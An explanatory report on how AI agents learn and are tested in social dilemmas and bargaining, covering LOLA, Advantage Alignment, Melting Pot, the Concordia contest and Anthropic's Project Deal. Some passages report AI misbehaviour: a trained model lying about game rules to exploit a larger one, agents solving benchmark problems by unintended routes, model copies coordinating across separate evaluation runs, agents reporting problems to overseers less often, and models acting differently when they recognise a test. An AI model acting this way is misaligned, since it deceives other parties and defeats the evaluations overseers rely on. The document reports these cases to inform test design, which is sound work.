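Strangers on the web can't train this way. Two competing assistant providers are unlikely to give each other their models' parameters or their users' payoffs. They also have no shared result to reward. If both assistants learned from the sum of the two payoffs, 4 + p + q, each would have a slope of +1 and would learn restraint. But a diner pays for a good evening of their own, so each provider has reason to reward only its own user's payoff, V₁ or V₂. A provider could simulate rivals during training and release a policy that no longer needs their data. How well that policy works would depend on how closely the simulated rivals resembled the real ones.

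### Which equilibrium the agents reach

When a game has several equilibria, the starting point and chance events in training can determine which one the agents reach. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* gives an example using Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. Pairs of copies played a Stag Hunt, with each copy learning separately. In this game, two hunters do best by hunting a stag together, but each can settle for a smaller, guaranteed hare. Hunting stag together and hunting hare separately are both equilibria. In 90% of runs, both agents learned to hunt hare. They earned 1.30 per round on average, although they could have earned almost 4.

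The same experiment included Chicken, the game that the restaurant dilemma becomes if restaurants cancel everything when both assistants hoard. Each of ten runs ended in one of the two equilibria that favour one player, and the favoured player varied from run to run. Someone who knew the payoffs and the learning algorithm could have predicted that one player would do better, but not which one.

The repeated Prisoner's Dilemma has infinitely many equilibria if the players are patient enough. In one of them, both players always defect. In another, both use tit-for-tat, cooperating first and then copying the other player's last move. Independent learners often miss the better equilibria, so researchers have looked for learning rules that find them.

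### When hoarding is a skill

The payoff table treats "hold several" as a single action, but an assistant has to find the booking sites, fill in forms and cancel in time. In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) studied games in which agents must learn both whether and how to cooperate.

To decide whether such a game is a social dilemma, Leibo and colleagues train policies under different conditions and classify each policy as cooperative or defecting by a measure of behaviour, such as how often the agent attacks. They then pair the policies and put the average long-run payoffs into a two-by-two table. Let R be the payoff for mutual cooperation, P for mutual defection, S for cooperating with a defector and T for defecting against a cooperator. The game is a sequential social dilemma if R > P, R > S, 2R > T + S, and either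 T > R (greed) or P > S (fear). The restaurant payoffs, with R = 3, P = 2, S = 1 and T = 4, satisfy all five inequalities, so that game involves both greed and fear.

Leibo and colleagues trained independent learners for 40 million steps in Gathering, a game in which two agents collect apples on a grid. Either agent can fire a beam that removes the other from play for a while. Hitting a rival earns nothing directly, but it leaves more apples for the shooter. The agents became aggressive when apples grew back slowly or a hit removed the rival for a long time, and were more peaceful when apples were plentiful.

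Larger neural networks made the agents more aggressive, because aiming at a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples. In a second game, Wolfpack, two wolves earn more by catching prey together, and larger networks led to more cooperation because hunting together was the harder skill. Greater capability therefore lets agents learn rewarding behaviour that was previously too difficult, whether aggressive or cooperative. Holding tables across a dozen websites is harder than booking one, so the restaurant case probably resembles Gathering, and more capable assistants might hoard more tables.

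Patience makes restraint possible in the repeated restaurant game, but it made agents more aggressive in Gathering. Agents that gave more weight to the future were more aggressive because the extra apples come only after the rival has gone. To predict the effect of patience, an analyst therefore has to check which gains and losses arrive late.

### Learning that anticipates the other agent's learning

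An independent learner ignores how its behaviour affects what the other agent learns. In opponent shaping, an agent takes this effect into account as it learns. Foerster and colleagues introduced an influential version called LOLA, short for "learning with opponent-learning awareness".

An independent learner improves V₁ for the opponent's current policy. A LOLA agent improves an estimate of what V₁ will be after the opponent has taken one learning step of its own. With two agents, the update for agent 1 is

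θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ ∇₁V₁ + δη (∇₂V₁)ᵀ ∇₁∇₂V₂

Here θ₁ and θ₂ are the agents' parameters, and ∇₁ and ∇₂ are the rates of change as θ₁ and θ₂ change, respectively. The raised T means transpose, which arranges the numbers so that they can be multiplied.

| Part of the update | Meaning | In the one-evening restaurant game |
|---|---|---|
| δ | The size of agent 1's learning step | Any small positive number |
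| ∇₁V₁ | How agent 1's reward changes with its own policy | −1 |
| η | The size of the learning step that agent 1 expects from agent 2 | Any small positive number |
| ∇₂V₁ | How agent 1's reward changes with agent 2's policy | +2 |
| ∇₁∇₂V₂ | How agent 1's policy changes what agent 2 learns to do | 0 |

The first two terms on the right, θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁, are the independent learner's update. LOLA adds the last term, which includes the +2 that independent learning leaves out. But in the one-evening game, the added term is 2 × 0 = 0. Assistant 2's payoff, 2 − q + 2p, has no pq term, so its slope in q is −1 whatever assistant 1 does. Assistant 1 therefore can't influence what assistant 2 learns, so LOLA leads to hoarding, as independent learning does.

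This changes when policies respond to past play. Suppose the assistants meet every week. Assistant 1 holds one table with probability a if assistant 2 showed restraint last week, and with probability b if it hoarded. Assistant 2 still shows restraint with a fixed probability q. Averaged over all weeks with discount factor d, assistant 2's payoff now changes with q at a rate of

−1 + 2d(a − b)

Restraint still lowers assistant 2's payoff by 1 this week, but it raises the chance that assistant 1 will show restraint next week. If d is 0.9, assistant 2 learns restraint when a exceeds b by more than 0.56. The threshold is 1/(2d), the same as when later partners had separate records of a defection, because both cases depend on how reliably good behaviour brings a better response.

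The cross-derivative ∇₁∇₂V₂ is now 2d for a and −2d for b. Since assistant 1 always gains from a higher q, LOLA's extra term pushes a up and b down, which leads assistant 1 to reward restraint and punish hoarding. The independent part of the update still pushes both probabilities down, so a rises only if the expected learning step η is large enough.

Foerster and colleagues tested LOLA in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Their payoffs were 4 lower than the restaurant payoffs, so the averages given here have 4 added. Over 50 training runs with exactly calculated gradients, pairs of independent learners averaged 2.02 a round and pairs of LOLA agents 2.94. The LOLA agents played tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for independent learners. When the agents had to estimate the gradients from sampled games, LOLA pairs still averaged 2.83.

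In a separate comparison, a LOLA agent paired with an independent learner earned 2.72 and its partner earned 2.46, both better than the 2.01 that two independent learners earned. So a developer has a selfish reason to adopt LOLA, and in this game the other side benefits too.

LOLA works less well when agents know less about each other. In the Coin Game, two agents collect coloured coins, and each loses points when the other takes a coin of its colour. LOLA agents that could see each other's parameters collected their own colour about 80% of the time. When each had to infer the other's policy from its moves, as strangers would, the figure fell to about 60%.

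LOLA also assumes that the opponent is an independent learner. *COLA* (2022) points out that this makes the method inconsistent when the opponent learns in any other way. For example, two LOLA agents each try to shape the other's learning while wrongly assuming that the other is not doing the same. LOLA is also impractical for models with billions of parameters, because its computation grows with the square of the number of parameters.

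### How language models adapt

The agents in these experiments learn by changing their parameters. Language-model agents can also adapt without any change to the model.

Within a conversation, a model's replies depend on the text so far, so it can respond to a partner's behaviour immediately. Weis and colleagues treat this as a fast form of learning inside a slower one. They trained small sequence models, which are not language models, on an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma. Each agent played half its games against another learner and half against fixed strategies drawn at random. To do well against this mix, the agents learned to adjust to each partner during the game.

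That flexibility made them exploitable. Weis and colleagues froze one adaptive agent and trained another against it. The new agent learned to extort it, cooperating just enough to keep its partner cooperating on unfair terms. When two extorting agents trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperation. Agents trained against the full mix of opponents ended up cooperating, while those trained only against other learners ended up defecting.

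Agents that received a description of their partner's strategy, or a label marking it as a learner, did the same. With this information, they did not need to learn from the partner's moves. The stable names that Friedman and Resnick studied work differently, by making punishment possible.

Operators can also edit prompts. If the company behind assistant 1 compares two versions for a month, the version that holds several tables will score 1 point higher on average, and the company has reason to keep it. This is a crude form of independent learning in which people choose the steps.

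Users can change the population of assistants by switching between them. Suppose a share q of diners use assistants that hold one table, and the rest use assistants that hoard tables. Against a randomly chosen opponent, an assistant that holds one table gets an average payoff of 1 + 2q, and a hoarding assistant gets 2 + 2q. Hoarding always pays 1 more, so diners who choose by results will switch to it, even though each switch lowers everyone else's average payoff. The average payoff across the population can fall from 3 to 2 even if no model learns anything.

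Finally, developers can train a model further, possibly on records of its encounters. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* warns that opponents could steer a model that learns from its interactions, even if they have no access to the model itself.

### Training language models in social dilemmas

*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues, 2025) tested whether language models repeat the failures of small networks. The researchers trained models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a standard method in which agents play a group of games from the same starting conditions and training reinforces the actions that led to above-average results. Each agent learned only from its own reward.

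The experiments used three two-player games. The first was an iterated Prisoner's Dilemma with the actions renamed A and B, so that models could not simply recognise it. In the second, agents divided hats, books and balls that they valued differently. The third, Trust-and-Split, allowed free conversation. In each round, each player received a private hand of rock, paper or scissors. The player with the winning hand valued each coin at 10, and the other valued it at 1. The players exchanged messages, then each proposed how many coins to take. Both would do best over time by telling the truth and giving all the coins to whoever valued them more.

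Independent training led to greedy play for every model family in every game. In Trust-and-Split, the agents honestly revealed their hands but still demanded all the coins. They earned 27.5 each per round, when nearly 50 was possible.

Piche and colleagues then trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model against a frozen copy of GPT-OSS-120B, a much larger OpenAI model set to a low level of reasoning. The smaller model learned to exploit the larger one, sometimes by claiming that scissors beat rock and that it therefore deserved the coins. A single run against GPT-5 nano produced a similar pattern. Stronger models, or the same models with more reasoning, might resist such a simple lie. But the result shows that a model's size doesn't protect it from an agent trained against it.

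*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* reports an even more one-sided outcome. Two independent copies of Gemma 2 2B learned to defect against each other in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and each earned 1.00 per round. The researchers then replaced one copy with a "shaper", whose prompt included a running count of earlier results. The opponent updated after every 20-round game, but the shaper updated only after five games, so its training rewarded moves that changed what the opponent learned between games. The shaper earned 3.96 per round and the opponent 0.10, although the opponent could have secured at least 1 by always defecting.

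The same method can also help both sides. In the Stag Hunt, where independent learners had usually settled for hare, a shaper brought both agents to a reward of about 3.96. When the researchers gave the shaper extra reward for mutual cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma, every run ended in cooperation. The shaper thus influenced its opponent toward whatever goal its reward specified. These results come from one small model that chose between single-token actions, so they don't show how well a shaper would work in open conversation.

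Piche and colleagues adapted a different method, Advantage Alignment, to train agents that cooperate without being easy to exploit. It relies on an action's advantage, which is how much better the rest of the game went after that action than in comparable games. Ordinary training reinforces agent 1's action at time t in proportion to its own advantage, A₁(t). Advantage Alignment uses

A₁(t) + βd × A₂(t) × (agent 1's recent advantages, added up)

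where A₂(t) is the other agent's advantage, β sets the strength of the added term, and the recent advantages count for less the older they are. If agent 1 has been doing well, the added term reinforces actions that help agent 2. If agent 1 has been doing badly, it discourages them. The result is a form of reciprocity, and the method avoids LOLA's costly second derivatives.

| Pairing in Trust-and-Split | First agent's reward per round | Second agent's reward per round |
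|---|---|---|
| Two greedy agents | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Two agents trained on the sum of both rewards | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Sum-of-rewards agent against greedy agent | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Two Advantage Alignment agents | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Advantage Alignment agent against greedy agent | 26.2 | 30.0 |

Agents trained on the sum of both agents' rewards did best with each other, but a greedy agent took most of their gains. Agents trained with Advantage Alignment missed some of the possible benefit but were better protected against greedy ones. When Piche and colleagues trained a new agent to maximise its own reward against a frozen Advantage Alignment agent, the new agent learned to cooperate. Prompting an untrained model to reciprocate worked in the Prisoner's Dilemma but not reliably in the two other games.

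The method is not yet dependable. Two of eight training runs ended in greedy play, and all three runs on Olmo 3, a model from another family, broke down and produced malformed text. Advantage Alignment also needs the other agent's rewards during training, which rival companies are unlikely to share. A developer can supply these rewards by simulating both agents, because the finished agent needs only its own observations.

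### Do pretrained norms make these predictions too pessimistic?

Most of the small networks in earlier MARL research started with random behaviour, whereas a language model starts with patterns from human writing, much of which concerns fairness, promises and reciprocity. It is also trained to be helpful. If those norms are strong, an assistant might hold only one table because that is how considerate people book, and the slope of −1 would matter little.

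Some evidence supports this view. *How a Cooperative-Override Circuit Suppresses Nash Play in Large Language Models* (2026) found that larger models cooperated at or near 100% of the time when the actions were labelled "Cooperate" and "Defect", whatever the payoffs. In Piche and colleagues' Prisoner's Dilemma, every model started out earning more than greedy play would, even when the actions were labelled A and B. Most developers don't train their assistants to win restaurant tables, so the pressure towards hoarding may be weak.

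But the cooperation in the labelled games depended on the action names. When the researchers renamed the actions "Circle" and "Square", all four models switched to an inconsistent mixture of the two. A booking site doesn't label its options "Cooperate" and "Defect", so an assistant would have to recognise the dilemma from the situation.

Training can also weaken cooperation without rewarding selfishness directly. *Coopshift* (Liu, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested seven small open models after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning on example answers, and after further training on preferences or rewards. Copies of each model played 200-round social dilemmas and could see either the last two rounds or the last forty. Averaged over six games, the longer history reduced cooperation by about 1 percentage point in the pretrained models, 8 points after fine-tuning and 11 points after the last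 stage. Most of this increase in the effect came before any training on preferences or rewards, so that training is not the only cause.

The pretrained models' higher cooperation may not always reflect a norm. In Liu and colleagues' version of the Prisoner's Dilemma with the longer history, the pretrained models cooperated about 54% of the time, and this barely changed when the benefit of cooperating fell by more than half. Because the game has only two actions, a steady rate near one half could be close to random choice. The fine-tuned models cooperated about 14% of the time, but some of this apparent loss of cooperation may come from models learning to respond to the game at all.

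Rewarding agents for teamwork doesn't necessarily make them more willing to report problems or more cooperative in other settings. After training their model on shared rewards, Zarov and colleagues found that agents still almost always refused harmful actions. At every stage they tested, at least 99% of agents acting as engineers refused to sign a falsified safety report. But in two of three scenarios, the agents became less likely to report problems to human overseers. The researchers suspect this happened because training never rewarded outside reporting, although their experiments don't isolate the cause. Cooperation in separate collective-action games also didn't improve consistently.

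These results make MARL more useful for predicting how agents will change than how they will behave at first. A restaurant assistant may well hold only one table when its provider first releases it. If the provider then rewards it only for how well its own diner's evening goes, each update favours hoarding tables, and its initial norms may not delay the change for long. In Piche and colleagues' experiment, the smaller model began to exploit GPT-OSS-120B after roughly 50 training steps. But commercial training combines many tasks and rewards, and none of these experiments measured how much selfish reward would outweigh the rest.

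## Designing a test with unfamiliar agents

Outsiders can rarely see how a provider trained its assistant, so they have to learn how it treats other agents by watching it interact with them. The easiest test partner to set up is a second copy of the same assistant. Researchers call a test against copies self-play, and a test against agents that someone else built or trained cross-play. A good self-play score is weak evidence of how well an assistant will do on the web, where most of the agents it meets will belong to other people.

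Copies of the same agent tend to read an ambiguous message the same way and settle on the same conventions, so they can coordinate without any skill at dealing with strangers. A generous agent that meets only its own copies also never faces a greedy one. Piche and colleagues' sum-of-rewards agents, for example, did very well together but lost most of their gains to a greedy agent.

### A ten-round tournament

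Suppose a tester enters three strategies in a tournament with the restaurant payoffs. "Always one" holds one table every evening, and "always several" holds several. "Copy" plays tit-for-tat, starting with one table. Each match lasts ten evenings, and a strategy's score is the sum of its payoffs.

| Match | First score | Second score | Joint score | Most that both could have gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
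| Always one against always one | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Always one against always several | 10 | 40 | 50 | 0 |
| Always one against copy | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |
| Always several against always several | 20 | 20 | 40 | 10 each |
| Always several against copy | 22 | 19 | 41 | 9 each |
| Copy against copy | 30 | 30 | 60 | 0 |

When a hoarder meets a copier, the hoarder gets 4 on the first evening and the copier gets 1. Both then hoard for nine evenings and get 2 each per evening, so the hoarder ends with 22 and the copier with 19.

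In self-play the three strategies score 30, 20 and 30. "Always one" and "copy" tie because they make exactly the same moves, so the test can't distinguish an assistant that anyone can exploit from one that defends itself. The average scores change when the tester mixes the strategies:

| Strategy | Against itself | Among equal thirds | Among half hoarders, half copiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always one | 30 | 23.3 | 20 |
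| Always several | 20 | 27.3 | 21 |
| Copy | 30 | 26.3 | 24.5 |

The last column shows the results after the always-one players have left, and the 20 is what a single newcomer of that type would average. Hoarding comes last in self-play but first when each type makes up a third of the players, where it takes 40 points from every always-one player it meets. Copying comes first once the always-one players have left.

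If o, s and c are the shares of always-one players, hoarders and copiers, a hoarder's average exceeds a copier's by 10o + s − 8c. With no always-one players, copying is therefore better once copiers make up more than a ninth of the population. Because the better strategy depends on the mix of players, a reported score is incomplete without a description of the co-players.

### Setting up the test

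1. **Choose the scenario.** The tester decides what the agents can see and do, and how the booking site responds. The agents shouldn't know which evening is the last, since that would undermine restraint.
2. **Choose co-players the agent has not met.** These can be other companies' models, simple scripted strategies, or agents trained specifically to exploit the one under test. The tester should keep some of them secret until the final run, since developers tune their agents to any opponent they know.
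3. **Mix the populations.** The agent should be in the majority in some runs and in the minority in others. If 90% of assistants copy and 10% hoard, a copier averages 28.9 and a hoarder 21.8. With the shares reversed, the copier averages 20.1 and the hoarder 20.2.
4. **Set what each principal wants.** The tester writes down each diner's payoffs separately from the instruction that the assistant receives, so that a vague instruction doesn't pass for a bad assistant.
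5. **Fix the measures.** Doing this before the first run prevents the tester from picking whichever measure flatters the agent.
6. **Run enough repetitions.** Language models can give different answers to the same prompt, so one match per pairing is too few.

Four measures cover most of what a tester needs: the agent's own reward, the joint reward, the distance from the Pareto frontier, and harm to outsiders. No single one is enough. The distance measure does not detect one-sided results such as the match between "always one" and "always several", which lies on the frontier although the separate scores are 10 and 40. The first three measures exclude the restaurants that lose bookings to late cancellations and the other diners who find no table, so the tester has to count held and cancelled tables to measure harm to outsiders.

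The number of repetitions depends on how the tester assigns partners. When the three types of partner are equally common, "always several" scores one point more than "copy" on average. If each match draws a partner at random, the draw alone gives the score a standard deviation of 9.0 for "always several" and 5.2 for "copy". The tester would then need about 430 matches for each strategy before the one-point gap was twice its standard error. If each strategy instead meets every type equally often, the draw adds no noise, and the tester needs repetitions only to average out variation in the agents' own behaviour.

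### Melting Pot

Game theorists have long run tournaments between strategies submitted by different research groups. Leibo, Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues (2021), in *Scalable Evaluation of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning with Melting Pot*, turned the idea into a standard set of tests for MARL. They give the example of a self-driving car company that doesn't know whether its cars will be a small minority or most of the traffic.

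A Melting Pot scenario combines a substrate (the map, objects and rules) with a background population of agents that the testers trained in advance. The agents under test, called the focal population, can practise in the substrate without limit but never with the background agents. *Melting Pot 2.0* (2022) explains that this isolates the effect of unfamiliar agents, because the focal agents already know the substrate.

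In resident mode, the focal agents outnumber the background agents, and the test shows whether the focal agents keep cooperating when a few unfamiliar agents are present. In visitor mode, the focal agents are the minority and have to fit in with the other agents' conventions. A third mode, universalization, fills every place with copies of one focal agent to show what would happen if every agent behaved the same way. The main score is the average reward of the focal agents alone. Testers can also measure the background agents' average reward and how equally they share it, which indicates whether the focal agents harm others.

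The first release had 21 substrates and about 85 scenarios, with between two and sixteen players. Leibo and colleagues gave many background agents special rewards to produce particular habits. In Clean Up, for example, agents must sometimes stop picking berries to clean a river, and one type of background agent cleans only if others do. To find out what scores were achievable, the researchers also trained "exploiters" directly on the test scenarios and ran agents that moved at random.

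They then tested three learning algorithms, each in a selfish version and in a "prosocial" version that shared rewards across the group. Several agents did well in self-play but badly with unfamiliar agents. In a Stag Hunt, the prosocial versions of two algorithms matched the selfish ones in self-play but scored closer to random play in the test scenarios, because they had learned only to cooperate and defectors took advantage of them. Selfish training did better overall, although in Clean Up only the prosocial agents learned to do significantly better than random.

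Background agents earned more on average alongside prosocial focal agents, but a tester who looked only at the focal agents' reward would prefer the selfish versions.

The universalization mode fills every place in a game with copies of a single agent. In one game about running chemical reactions, agents that had trained as a team did well together but poorly in this mode, because some had learned specialised jobs and relied on others to do the rest.

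### Concordia and its contest

Melting Pot's agents see images and move around a map, so they can't negotiate in words. Concordia, an open-source simulation platform from Google DeepMind, supports similar tests in text. Each agent describes its intended action in ordinary language. A component called the Game Master then determines the outcome and sends the agents their observations.

*Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) reports on a contest held on this platform for NeurIPS 2024, a machine-learning conference. The contest drew 197 participants, and 25 teams submitted final agents. The five settings were friends choosing a pub, merchants haggling over fruit, workers deciding whether to strike, two villages negotiating an alliance against raiders, and reality-show contestants playing games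 such as the Prisoner's Dilemma.

Every agent ran on the same model, Gemma 2 with 9 billion parameters, so richer teams could not win by using a stronger one. The teams wrote only the scaffolding, which is the code that manages memory, does calculations and determines what the model is asked. They had two months to try their agents on public scenarios. The organisers then ran the final agents on 14 held-back scenarios, in both resident and visitor mode. Some of the background players were naively generous, some were stubborn, and some cooperated only if others did.

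The organisers chose settings in which an agent does well mainly by finding gains that others share, though they included some uncooperative background players. A high score is therefore evidence that an agent can find mutual gains, but weaker evidence about how it would handle encounters like the one-evening restaurant game, where the selfish choice is better for an assistant whatever the other one does.

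The average score was 0.426 on a scale from 0 to 1. Only five agents clearly beat the organisers' baseline, a simple "rational agent". Before the contest, the organisers had labelled each scenario with the skills they thought it required. The expected score was 10 to 20 percentage points lower for each of these skills a scenario required: persuasion, negotiation, coordination, following conventions and discouraging antisocial behaviour.

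The five leading agents and the baseline then played one another. The organisers ranked agents by Elo, a rating calculated from wins and losses. The leader of the first phase fell from 1588 to 1433 and finished last of the six, behind the baseline, which had come sixteenth in that phase. The agent that had been fourth won. Part of this reversal could be chance, since only 26 points had separated the first five agents. Smith and colleagues acknowledge that Elo is sensitive to noise when differences are small.

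The eventual winner's place in the first phase also depended on how the organisers combined the results. It came second when they counted how many rivals each agent beat head to head, eighth under another voting rule, and thirteenth when they treated every run as a separate election. In the final, every method they applied gave the same top three in the same order.

Several teams said that their agents had scored much higher on the public scenarios than on the hidden ones, which suggests that the teams had tuned the agents too closely to the public set. Gemma 2 also sometimes produced text unrelated to the task. It was a small model even in 2024, so the average of 0.426 is weak evidence of what the agents of late 2026 could achieve. Testing agents in hidden scenarios with unfamiliar co-players works with any model.

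### Multi-agent tests in developers' system cards

In a system card, a developer describes a new model's capabilities and safety tests. Few cards include a test in which several agents interact. In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, a post of 26 August 2026 for the Cooperative AI Foundation, Anderson lists only two sources of such tests: some basic capability tests in the card for Claude Opus 5, and Vending-Bench Arena, a simulated market in which agents run competing vending machines.

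The Opus 5 tests in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) measure how well copies of the model work together on a single task when they can message one another. On BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web, a team of ten answered 93.6% of questions correctly, 3.1 percentage points more than the best single agent. Anthropic estimates that the team was also 5.9 times faster than a single agent with a large token budget. On ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code, a team of five reached a score of 0.6 in less than half the time a single agent took. These results are useful to a company that wants to run a team of agents, but they don't show how Opus 5 treats an agent with a different principal, because no such agent took part.

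Anderson's list omits a multi-agent BrowseComp score that Anthropic had reported for Claude Opus 4.6, but that was another test of teamwork. The list also predates the September system cards for Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5. The agents section in the summary of Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5 covers coding, computer use, influence campaigns and prompt injection. OpenAI extended the GPT-6 Astra card on 29 September to cover "dots", its new always-on agents. Always-on agents that act for individual users are likely to meet other people's agents often, so tests with unfamiliar co-players matter more for them than for a chatbot.

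Anderson concedes that a test of a single agent might in theory bring out the same worrying behaviour, but he objects that it can't show how a group would develop or what its members could do together. A developer could start to study these group effects by running its model in visitor mode among models from other companies. Visitor mode has been a standard method in multi-agent reinforcement learning since 2021.

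### What can make the results misleading

An agent may behave better, or just differently, if it recognises a test. Piche and colleagues guarded against this by renaming the actions in their Prisoner's Dilemma. A tester can go further by hiding the dilemma inside an ordinary job, such as booking dinner through a realistic website, and comparing the results with those from an openly artificial version. A large difference would mean that the artificial test is a poor guide. Developers can also examine the model's internals, as Anthropic does when it assesses the reliability of its alignment tests, but outside testers of a closed model usually can't.

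Agents can also find a test's answers or find each other. In the BrowseComp runs for Opus 4.6, Anthropic found 11 more problems that the agents had solved in unintended ways. It blocked the leaks and reran those problems, and the agents still solved eight. According to Anderson, the UK AI Security Institute found copies of Claude Mythos 5 using public code repositories to coordinate across separate evaluation runs. Runs that influence one another provide less evidence than the same number of independent runs, so a tester should cut the connections between runs and search the logs for shared files and accounts.

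Toy payoffs can also change how a model behaves. *GT-HarmBench* found that showing a model a table of numbers can make it more selfish, and few real bookings come with such a table. Melting Pot's agents had to discover the rewards by playing, and Concordia's agents read descriptions of a situation. In the Concordia contest, however, a language model also turned the outcomes into scores, so its errors became part of the results. People should check a sample of such scores. Results from even a detailed simulation need caution, as TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) notes about a simulated vending business.

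Testers often invent the scenario too, and may happen to pick one that produces an unusual result. Anthropic describes a partial remedy on its Alignment Science Blog. Its researchers write simulated deployments, review the transcripts by hand, try slight variations of the same scenario and estimate roughly how often the behaviour occurs. A restaurant tester could change the town, the cancellation rules and the wording of the request to see whether the hoarding persists.

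Many tests use only one family of models. All the contest's agents ran on Gemma 2, and Anthropic ran its 45-agent search for software vulnerabilities on two Claude models. Using one model made sense for the contest, which compared scaffolding, but a test of how unfamiliar agents interact needs models from several developers. The number of matches rises quickly as models are added. Six models make 21 pairings if each is also paired with itself, and 30 matches per pairing come to 630. Whenever a developer updates a model, the tester has to repeat that model's matches.

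The principals are usually also invented, and small errors in the preferences assigned to them can change the outcome. In the tournament with the population split into equal thirds, hoarding averaged 27.3 and copying 26.3. If being the only hoarder is worth 3.5 to a diner instead of 4, hoarding averages 25.5 and copying wins. A tester can ask real diners what they value, or vary the payoffs and report where the ranking changes.

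Adding two diners' payoffs also assumes that a point is worth the same to both. Smith and colleagues avoided this problem by using settings where they already knew what counted as cooperation and scoring agents on that. A tester without such settings can still check whether an outcome lies on the Pareto frontier, which requires only each diner's ranking of the outcomes.

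## Testing agents that bargain for different people

When two agents haggle over a price, both principals' gains are in dollars, so they are easier to compare than how much two diners enjoy an evening. A tester who knows the worst price each principal would accept can work out whether a deal was possible, whether the agents reached one and how they divided the gain.

### The bargaining range

A seller will accept no less than a price s, and a buyer will pay no more than a price b. If s is below b, the prices between them form the bargaining range, and any price in it leaves both people better off than no sale. The surplus, b − s, is the total gain from the sale. At a price p, the seller gains p − s and the buyer gains b − p, so the seller's share of the surplus is (p − s)/(b − s).

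In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), an experiment in which agents traded employees' belongings, a weaker model sold a broken folding bike for 38 dollars. In a parallel run with the same human seller and buyer, a stronger model sold it for 65. Suppose, as an invented example, that the seller would have accepted as little as 35 dollars and the buyer would have paid up to 80. The seller would then have gained 3 dollars from the first sale and 30 from the second, while the buyer would have gained 42 and 15.

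| Outcome | Seller's gain | Buyer's gain | Seller's share of the surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sale at 38 | 3 | 42 | 7% |
| Sale at 57.50 | 22.50 | 22.50 | 50% |
| Sale at 65 | 30 | 15 | 67% |
| No sale | 0 | 0 | None: the surplus of 45 is lost |

An agent can fail its principal here by missing a possible deal, which wastes 45 dollars and counts as conflict, or by making a deal that gives away most of its principal's share, as in the sale at 38. A tester needs to count completed deals and check their prices, because the count reveals only the first kind of failure and the prices only the second.

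The test should also include buyers and sellers whose price limits don't overlap. If the buyer will pay at most 30 and the seller needs more than that, the seller's agent should walk away, and a sale counts as an error.

As in the internet bill example, private information (here, each principal's limit) can prevent a deal even if both agents bargain sensibly. Suppose the seller's agent can name one price, take it or leave it, and believes that the buyer's limit is equally likely to be anything from 20 to 100 dollars. A price p of at least 35 then sells with probability (100 − p)/80, so the seller's expected gain is

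(p − 35)(100 − p)/80

This is largest at 67.50, halfway between 35 and 100. A buyer with a limit of 80 accepts. A buyer with a limit of 60 refuses, although a sale would have created 25 dollars of surplus. The agent estimates a 41% chance of losing a possible sale this way, even though it is doing the best it can for the seller. A few failed deals are therefore weak evidence that an agent is bad.

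Haggling in several steps lets the agents learn more about each other, but it can also reveal a principal's limit. In the run that ended at 65, the buyer's agent advertised that it had up to 100 dollars to spend on a bike. The seller's agent suggested 75, the buyer's agent offered 55, and they split the difference. Everyone in the experiment had the same budget of 100 dollars, so the advertisement revealed less than it would have in an ordinary market.

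Many negotiations cover more than price, so even a completed deal can waste surplus. Suppose the seller could deliver the bike for 5 dollars, and delivery is worth 15 to the buyer. If they agree on 60 dollars without delivery, the seller gains 25 and the buyer 20. If they agree on 70 with delivery, the seller gains 30 and the buyer 25. An agent that negotiates only the price will miss the second deal, which is better for both sides.

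### Project Deal

Anthropic recruited 69 employees at its San Francisco office in December 2025 and gave each a $100 budget. Its model Claude interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. Each employee's answers went into their agent's prompt. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals in the company's Slack channels without consulting the employees they represented.

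The market had four parallel runs. In two of them, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's frontier model. In the other two, each participant had a 50% chance of getting Claude Haiku 4.5, the company's smallest model, instead. Participants didn't know that the models differed, or which run's deals would be carried out. That run used only Opus, and its agents made 186 deals worth just over 4,000 dollars in total. People then met and exchanged the goods.

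In the mixed markets, people were assigned a model at random, so a consistent difference between the two groups probably comes from the models. The p-value in the table is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the models were equally good. Researchers usually call a result statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05.

| Measure | Opus 4.5 compared with Haiku 4.5 | p-value |
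|---|---|---|
| Deals per person | 2.07 more | 0.001 |
| Chance that a listed item sells | 6.6 percentage points higher | 0.057 |
| Price of the same item, as seller | 2.68 dollars higher | 0.030 |
| Price of the same item, as buyer | 2.45 dollars lower | 0.015 |

The price estimates use all 782 deals from the four markets. Among the 44 items that sold in both mixed markets, once through each model, Opus got 3.64 dollars more on average. The median price was 12 dollars and the mean about 20, so these differences are sizeable. However, the 27-dollar gap for the bike is about ten times the average effect.

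Some of the Opus agents' advantage may come from finding better trading partners rather than from haggling. An Opus agent asked 60 dollars for a lab-grown ruby, and several interested agents bid it up to 65. A Haiku agent asked 40 for the same ruby and let a buyer talk it down to 35. Both skills help the seller, but a tester who wants to measure bargaining alone has to fix the partners in advance.

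Agents in one market compete for the same buyers, so the Opus agents' extra deals may have replaced deals that Haiku agents would otherwise have made. The real market had 186 deals, slightly fewer than the average of 199 in the other three, two of which included Haiku agents. These totals give no reason to think that giving everyone the stronger model would produce many more trades.

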